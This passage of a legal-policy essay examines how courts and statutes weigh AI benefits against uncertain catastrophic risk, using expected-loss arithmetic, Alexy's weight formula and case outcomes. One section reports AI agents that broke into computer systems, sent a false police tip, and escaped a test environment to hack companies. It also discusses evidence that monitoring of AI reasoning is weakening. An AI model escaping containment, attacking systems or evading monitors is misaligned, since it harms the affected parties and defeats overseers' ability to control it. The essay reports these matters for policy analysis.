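| SB 1047 | No release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | No release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Amended before taking effect |
| SB 53 | The developer's own published framework | In effect |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The developer's own published framework | Due in January 2027 |
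| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligent AI | Proposed |

The last of these is a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits the bill treats as precursors, so a developer could not defend a banned system by arguing that it would cure cancer. Lawyers would argue instead about which systems the definitions cover. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI.

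### Unlawful until justified

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes a middle course between disclosure and a ban. High-risk AI would be unlawful until its provider proved to a public authority that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. Applicants for a nuclear license already have to prove that a reactor is safe. The provider's justification, or a summary of it, would be public. The draft AI Act that the paper discusses did not require this.

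Malgieri and Pasquale argue that regulators who wait for harm before acting are at a disadvantage, because jobs and growth are easier to count than discrimination and large companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. Banning a popular product can also hurt its users. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, some users who had come to depend on them were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that requiring a license before release would have avoided this distress, since nobody depends on a product that has not come out yet.

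Licensing could also allow good uses of a technology while blocking bad ones. Researchers found that people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease tended to move their mouse with slight tremors that only software could detect. Under the proposal, a clinic could get a license to use this pattern for early diagnosis, but a company could not get one to avoid hiring sick people.

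Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that licensing every company that uses AI may look unworkable because there are so many. They suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as systems that affect more than a million people. But they concede that a start-up can also build a dangerous system, which weakens the case for a threshold based on size. They also accept that the standards bodies the AI Act relies on would need investment before they could judge civil rights questions.

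Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States, where a developer could claim a constitutional right to collect and analyze information. Malgieri and Pasquale compare a license to a city's parade permit. They also cite a 2021 ruling on the facial recognition company Clearview AI's challenge to a state privacy law, in which an Illinois court applied only a moderately strict test to the law. But that case concerned biometric data, and a court might be stricter with a law that required companies to get a license before releasing a chatbot.

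Their proposal still requires some weighing. They would license facial recognition to find terrorists but not to catch speeding drivers, a distinction that depends on how valuable each use is. The applicant would have to prove that value and would be denied a license if the evidence was poor. This works best for a system with a single purpose, such as detecting Parkinson's disease. The developer of a general-purpose model would need permission for millions of uses, most of which it could not list in advance.

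## What decides whether a justification succeeds

The nine disputes in the table differ in who bore the burden of proof and in several other ways that affected the results.

| Dispute | Who had to justify what | Burden of proof | Uncertain harm | Alternatives examined | How closely judges looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | Police, for scanning crowds | Police | Unknown bias counted against police, hypothetical future uses did not | Not on appeal | Closely on legality, lightly on balance | Police lost in Wales, won in London |
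| Passenger screening and SyRI | Governments, for processing data | Mainly governments | Possible bias counted against the Dutch state | Briefly | Closely | Screening continued within limits, SyRI ended |
| Farm products | EU institutions and Italy, for restrictions | Authorities first, then the pesticide maker | Counted if science supported it | Very little | Lightly, except for Italy | EU restrictions stood, Italy could not rely on precaution alone |
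| Automated hiring | Employers, for screening methods | Applicants on effect and alternative, employers on necessity | Applicants must first prove an unequal effect | Only if applicants prove one | No ruling on necessity yet | Workday case pending |
| Asbestos | EPA, for its 1989 ban | EPA | Unquantified deaths could decide only close cases | In detail | Closely | Most of the ban fell |
| Nuclear reactors | Applicants, for safety | Applicants, before the regulator | Regulators could accept remote risks | In US environmental reviews | Lightly on science | Licensing mostly continued |
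| Particle accelerators | Nobody, because the cases ended early | Objectors | Courts found it speculative or unexplained | No | Courts never reached the science | Colliders kept running |
| Chatbot injuries | Developers, for design choices | Usually the injured, partly developers in California | Counts by probability once someone is hurt | Safer designs | No verdict yet | Pending or settled |
| AI laws | Developers, for the risk they leave | Mostly developers, judging themselves | Varies with the law and the developer's own limits | EU law will require feasible safeguards | No ruling on "acceptable" risk yet | Few limits on release |

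Strong evidence of harm did not guarantee success. The EPA lost most of its asbestos ban, while the European Commission kept pesticide restrictions based on weaker evidence.

### One release, counted in two ways

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that would bring benefits of $20 billion a year. The model also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people. Everyone accepts these figures, though in a real case someone would dispute them.

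To compare the two, a court needs a dollar value for a life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million, in 2025 dollars. Such values are based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

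The expected loss from the release is then

1/10,000 × 1 million × $14.2 million = $1.42 billion a year.

A court that compares the total benefit with the total expected loss, as Posner did for an accelerator, would approve the release. If the chance of the accident were 1 in 500, the expected loss would be $28.4 billion and the same court would refuse. The court's decision would change at a chance of about 1 in 710.

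Suppose the company could postpone the release for more testing, which would cost $500 million in lost benefits and halve the risk. If the original risk were 1 in 10,000, the delay would reduce the expected loss by $710 million, so a court that judged each precaution separately, as under the Hand formula, would require it.

| Yearly chance of the accident | Net value of release now | Net value of release after the delay | Net value of no release |
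|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $18.58 billion | $18.79 billion | $0 |
| 1 in 500 | −$8.4 billion | $5.3 billion | $0 |

The delay is the best option in both rows, but a court that compares only immediate release with no release never considers it. At 1 in 10,000, the court lets the company skip a worthwhile precaution, and at 1 in 500 it blocks a model that would be worth releasing after the tests.

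The delay is worthwhile whenever the original risk is above about 1 in 14,200. If the risk is between that figure and 1 in 710, a court that compares total benefits and harms would let the company release at once, while a court that asks whether the precaution was worthwhile would make it wait. The choice of test matters a great deal for capable AI, because large benefits make almost any risk look acceptable in a comparison of totals but don't excuse a company for skipping a precaution that had little downside.

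The case for the delay is fairly sensitive to the value used, though. With the department's 2016 value of $9.9 million, the delay would save $495 million, slightly less than it costs. But a value based on small, separate risks may be far too low for a disaster that kills a million people at once and wrecks the places where they lived.

### The same release in court

Few judges would make this calculation, and many would never need to. The next table covers the case where good evidence supports the 1 in 10,000 figure.

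| Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A resident asks a US federal court to stop the release | She probably lacks standing |
| Families sue a company that skipped the delay, after an accident | They can show carelessness but may fail to prove that it caused the deaths |
| A worker challenges the release under US discrimination law | She has no claim unless the model disadvantages a protected group |
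| A European government uses the model and residents bring a human rights claim | If judges accept that the risk interferes with a right, the government must explain why it did not wait |
| An EU authority with the power to ban the model does so | Judges uphold the ban unless it is manifestly inappropriate |
| A US agency bans the model under a law like the original chemicals statute | The ban fails if the agency did not consider the delay |
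| A licensing law allows a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 | The regulator refuses, even after the delay |
| No agency acts and nobody is hurt | The release goes ahead without any court judging it |

The resident's difficulty is that her own share of the risk is tiny. If all the victims lived in the United States, which has about 340 million people, her yearly chance of dying in the accident would be 1 in 3.4 million. At the department's price, avoiding that risk is worth about $4 a year. Reaching $1.42 billion requires adding up everybody's $4, and the judges in *Bridges* declined to add up risks in this way for passers-by.

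The families would have trouble proving that the delay would have prevented the accident. It would have halved the chance of an accident, so without further evidence there is a 50 percent chance that it would have prevented this one, and the ordinary civil standard requires more than 50 percent. To meet that standard, the families would need to know how the model failed and whether the extra tests would have exposed that failure. A company could therefore be careless in skipping a precaution and still owe nothing, if the precaution would have removed half the risk or less and nobody can reconstruct the accident.

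### Scoring harms that have no price

Judges applying proportionality often compare things that no agency has priced, such as privacy and public safety. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the German legal theorist Robert Alexy offers a way to score them. He wanted to answer critics who thought balancing was not a rational method.

Robert Alexy grades an interference with a right as light, moderate or serious, and illustrates the grades with the numbers 1, 2 and 4. He uses the same grades for the harm that would follow if the state did not interfere, and divides the first number by the second. The interference is justified if the result is below 1. Germany's Constitutional Court treated compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with the manufacturers' freedom, and the dangers of smoking as a serious reason for it. The result is 1/4, so the warnings are justified.

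The full version, which he calls the weight formula, has two more factors on each side:

weight of *A* against *B* = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂).

The number 1 marks the values for *A*, and 2 marks those for *B*. *I* is the seriousness of the interference, and *W* is the general importance of the right or interest, whatever the particular case. *R* is the reliability of the factual claims on that side, set at 1 if they are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are only not evidently false. *A* prevails if the result is above 1, and *B* prevails if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the decision to someone's discretion.

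Suppose an authority wants to block an AI release, sacrificing a moderate but undisputed benefit to protect people from a serious harm. If the two interests are equally important in general, whether the block is justified depends on how reliable the evidence of danger is.

| Evidence of the danger | Benefit | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2 × 1 | 4 × 1 | 1/2, the danger prevails |
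| Plausible | 2 × 1 | 4 × 1/2 | 1, a stalemate |
| Not evidently false | 2 × 1 | 4 × 1/4 | 2, the benefit prevails |

The last row is a simplified version of the approval claim, in which a certain, moderate benefit outweighs a serious but doubtful harm. Giving life greater general importance than commercial freedom can reverse that outcome. If life scores 4 and commercial freedom scores 1, the result drops from 2 to 1/2 and the authority may block the release.

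Alexy also uses the formula to work out a grade that a court did not state. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the country's ban on cannabis although it found the legislature's factual assumptions only "maintainable". Even if the danger to public health was serious, which scores 4, this uncertainty halves the score to 2. Alexy infers that the ban interfered with liberty at most moderately, because a serious interference would have outweighed the danger.

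It is unclear how the formula should account for a small probability of an AI disaster. *R* measures confidence in the facts, so if engineers were very confident that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing disaster, the danger would count in full. If a judge instead used *R* to reflect the low probability, the danger would count for a quarter of its full weight, whether its chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. Even Alexy's finer scale has only nine grades, from 1 to 256, so a million deaths could weigh at most 256 times as much as the most trivial harm.

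The philosopher Jürgen Habermas also criticized balancing, writing that judges without rational standards weigh "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes a related worry that balancing deprives rights of the legal force they ought to have. *Alexy’s Theory of Proportionality* presents the objections that judges can choose the numbers that give the result they want, and that three factors cannot capture a hard conflict over human rights.

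The most damaging objection is that the arithmetic treats ranks as quantities. Light, moderate and serious only put harms in order, and nothing shows that a serious harm is exactly twice as bad as a moderate one. If a serious harm scored 10 instead of 4, the ratio in the last row of the table would be 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, and the authority could block the release on the same facts.

Alexy accepts that law allows only crude grades and that the numbers only illustrate a judge's reasoning. He replies to Habermas that courts give reasons for their grades, and that other people can dispute those reasons. He answers the objection that free speech and personal dignity have no common measure by saying that a court compares how much each matters under the constitution. His replies are a fair defense of balancing but a weak defense of multiplying the numbers. The formula is useful mainly because a judge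 using it has to state how reliable the evidence of danger is, which courts can otherwise leave vague.

### Cases lost in the weighing and cases that never reached it

Courts weigh harm against benefit less often than the names of the tests suggest, although the approval claim begins with the premise that they weigh the two.

*Bridges* shows how easily the reasons for a result get mixed up. The police won on proportionality but lost overall, yet SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020) has a headline that sounds like a police victory. The Court of Appeal's declaration in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) covered the two days in Cardiff and also the force's use of the cameras "on an ongoing basis".

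Few objectors have lost at the stage where the court weighs benefits against harms. Bridges and the opponents of naval sonar did, and the passengers' group lost in part, since the CJEU let the screening continue. Governments have also lost at this stage. The Dutch government lost SyRI because it failed to show a fair balance, and EPA lost its asbestos ban partly because some of the costs per life saved shocked the judges.

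Many more cases ended before a court ruled on justification. Thompson and Carlo chose not to argue proportionality in London, Wagner lacked standing to challenge the collider, and the Character.AI case settled. Mobley's case has not reached that stage, because he is still trying to prove that Workday's software has an unequal effect. An early ending can also protect a restriction, as when the industry's challenge to the 2024 asbestos ban failed for lack of standing.

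If judges weigh an objection and conclude that the technology's benefits outweigh its harms, the next objector will need better evidence of harm. If they dismiss the objection for lack of standing, they leave that question open, so someone with a concrete injury can try again. The technology stays in use in both cases.

Counts of AI cases are little help in estimating how often courts weigh competing interests. Of the 559 federal opinions that Yu and Hutson classified, the largest group, 217, concerned the use of AI in litigation, such as court papers written by a chatbot. They also compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents and found large gaps between the harms people report and those that reach a judge.

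Even German judges who strike down a statute as disproportionate seldom do so by ranking one value above another. More often they find that the law pursues its aim inconsistently, is poorly suited to it, or burdens a few people too heavily. So the first premise is true of some important cases but not in general.

### Benefits measured in a trial

The premise that capable AI has large, documented benefits is the best supported of the five, at least for particular uses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, AI software decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them spot suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

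Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. Cancers that appeared between screenings were somewhat rarer in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to check whether AI made these cancers much more common, and it found that AI did not.

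This is much better evidence than most defendants in the nine disputes had. A hospital could use it in a proportionality or negligence case, and an opponent would struggle to call the benefit speculative.

However, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. The review found good evidence that AI helps doctors detect things in images and during procedures. For open-ended diagnosis, it found only one randomized trial, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result shows that a capable system does not automatically improve its users' performance.

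The developer of a general-purpose model could not rely on the Swedish result, because the software in that trial did a single job. It also could not always rely on the total benefits of its own model, because a jury may be weighing only one design choice. In the hypothetical release, the relevant benefit would then be the $500 million that the delay would cost, not the whole $20 billion. The premise is correct about the size of the benefits, but courts often need to consider only a small part of them.

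### Risks that are becoming harder to observe

The premise that the gravest risks are uncertain is also true, and recent evidence has made it both weaker and stronger.

It is weaker because some of the steps toward a disaster have now happened. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter 2026) describes OpenAI agents that spent several days breaking into computer systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from a test environment and hacked several companies. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but an objector can now use real events to describe how an AI system gets out of its developer's control. The German woman who feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole had no such events to cite.

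The uncertainty has grown because developers are losing some of their means of checking their systems. They often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes out while planning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. Both publications say that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and that one of the recent incidents occurred during AISI's own testing.

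Weaker monitoring reduces the value of a clean test record. Suppose experts think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is prone to sabotage, and the model then passes every test. If the monitors would have caught a saboteur 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = about 1.1 percent.

If monitoring would have caught it only half the time, the chance is still about 5.3 percent. The same clean record then does much less to help a company that must prove its system is safe, but poor monitoring helps a company if its opponents must prove the danger.

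### When uncertain harm counts

The premise that courts discount uncertain harm is the least reliable of the five. Courts gave such harm weight when the side that wanted to use the technology had to remove the doubt, as in the SyRI case, or when an authority could act on a scientifically supported suspicion, as it did against feed antibiotics. They gave it little weight when objectors had to show that they personally would probably suffer, or when EPA relied on deaths it had not quantified.

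In the collider case, German judges had a good reason to reject a claim made without explaining how the disaster would happen, but that reason does not apply to a danger whose probability experts dispute.

Suppose half the credible experts put the yearly chance of the million-death accident at 1 in 100 and the other half at 1 in a million. A judge who trusts both groups equally should use the average, about 1 in 200. That makes the expected loss about $71 billion, so the release fails the total comparison. If the judge gives the pessimists only a 10 percent chance of being right, the average is about 1 in 1,000. The release then passes, but the $500 million delay would reduce the expected loss by about $7.1 billion. Disagreement among experts is a poor reason to treat the risk as zero, because even a small chance that the pessimists are right can account for most of the expected loss.

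No US court in the nine disputes averaged expert opinions in this way. The Hand formula and the asbestos court's test for an unreasonable risk both allow it, but the rules for standing and emergency injunctions mostly do not. An objector's choice of claim can therefore matter more than the quality of the evidence about the risk.

### Whose decision gets deference

The premise that courts defer to whoever made the decision is roughly right for public agencies on scientific questions. EU judges gave the Commission wide latitude on pesticides, and the US Supreme Court did the same for the nuclear regulator on buried waste. But the Fifth Circuit did not defer to the EPA on asbestos, partly because the statute required more evidence than usual.

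A company usually cannot justify its conduct by relying on its own judgment. Jurors do not have to accept a developer's opinion that its chatbot was safe enough, and an employer has to prove that its screening is necessary. A proposal to give providers under the EU's AI Act the same protection as company directors would change this, but no court has adopted it.

Courts that deferred to agencies upheld both nuclear licenses and the bans on feed antibiotics, so deference did not always favor approval. US agencies have so far made few decisions to approve or ban the most capable AI models, which leaves courts with few to review.

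If a regulator had the power to order the $500 million delay, courts would probably defer to its decision whether it ordered the delay or considered and rejected it, as long as it explained its reasons. A jury would not defer to a company that skipped the delay on its own judgment, but the company would face a jury only after an accident.
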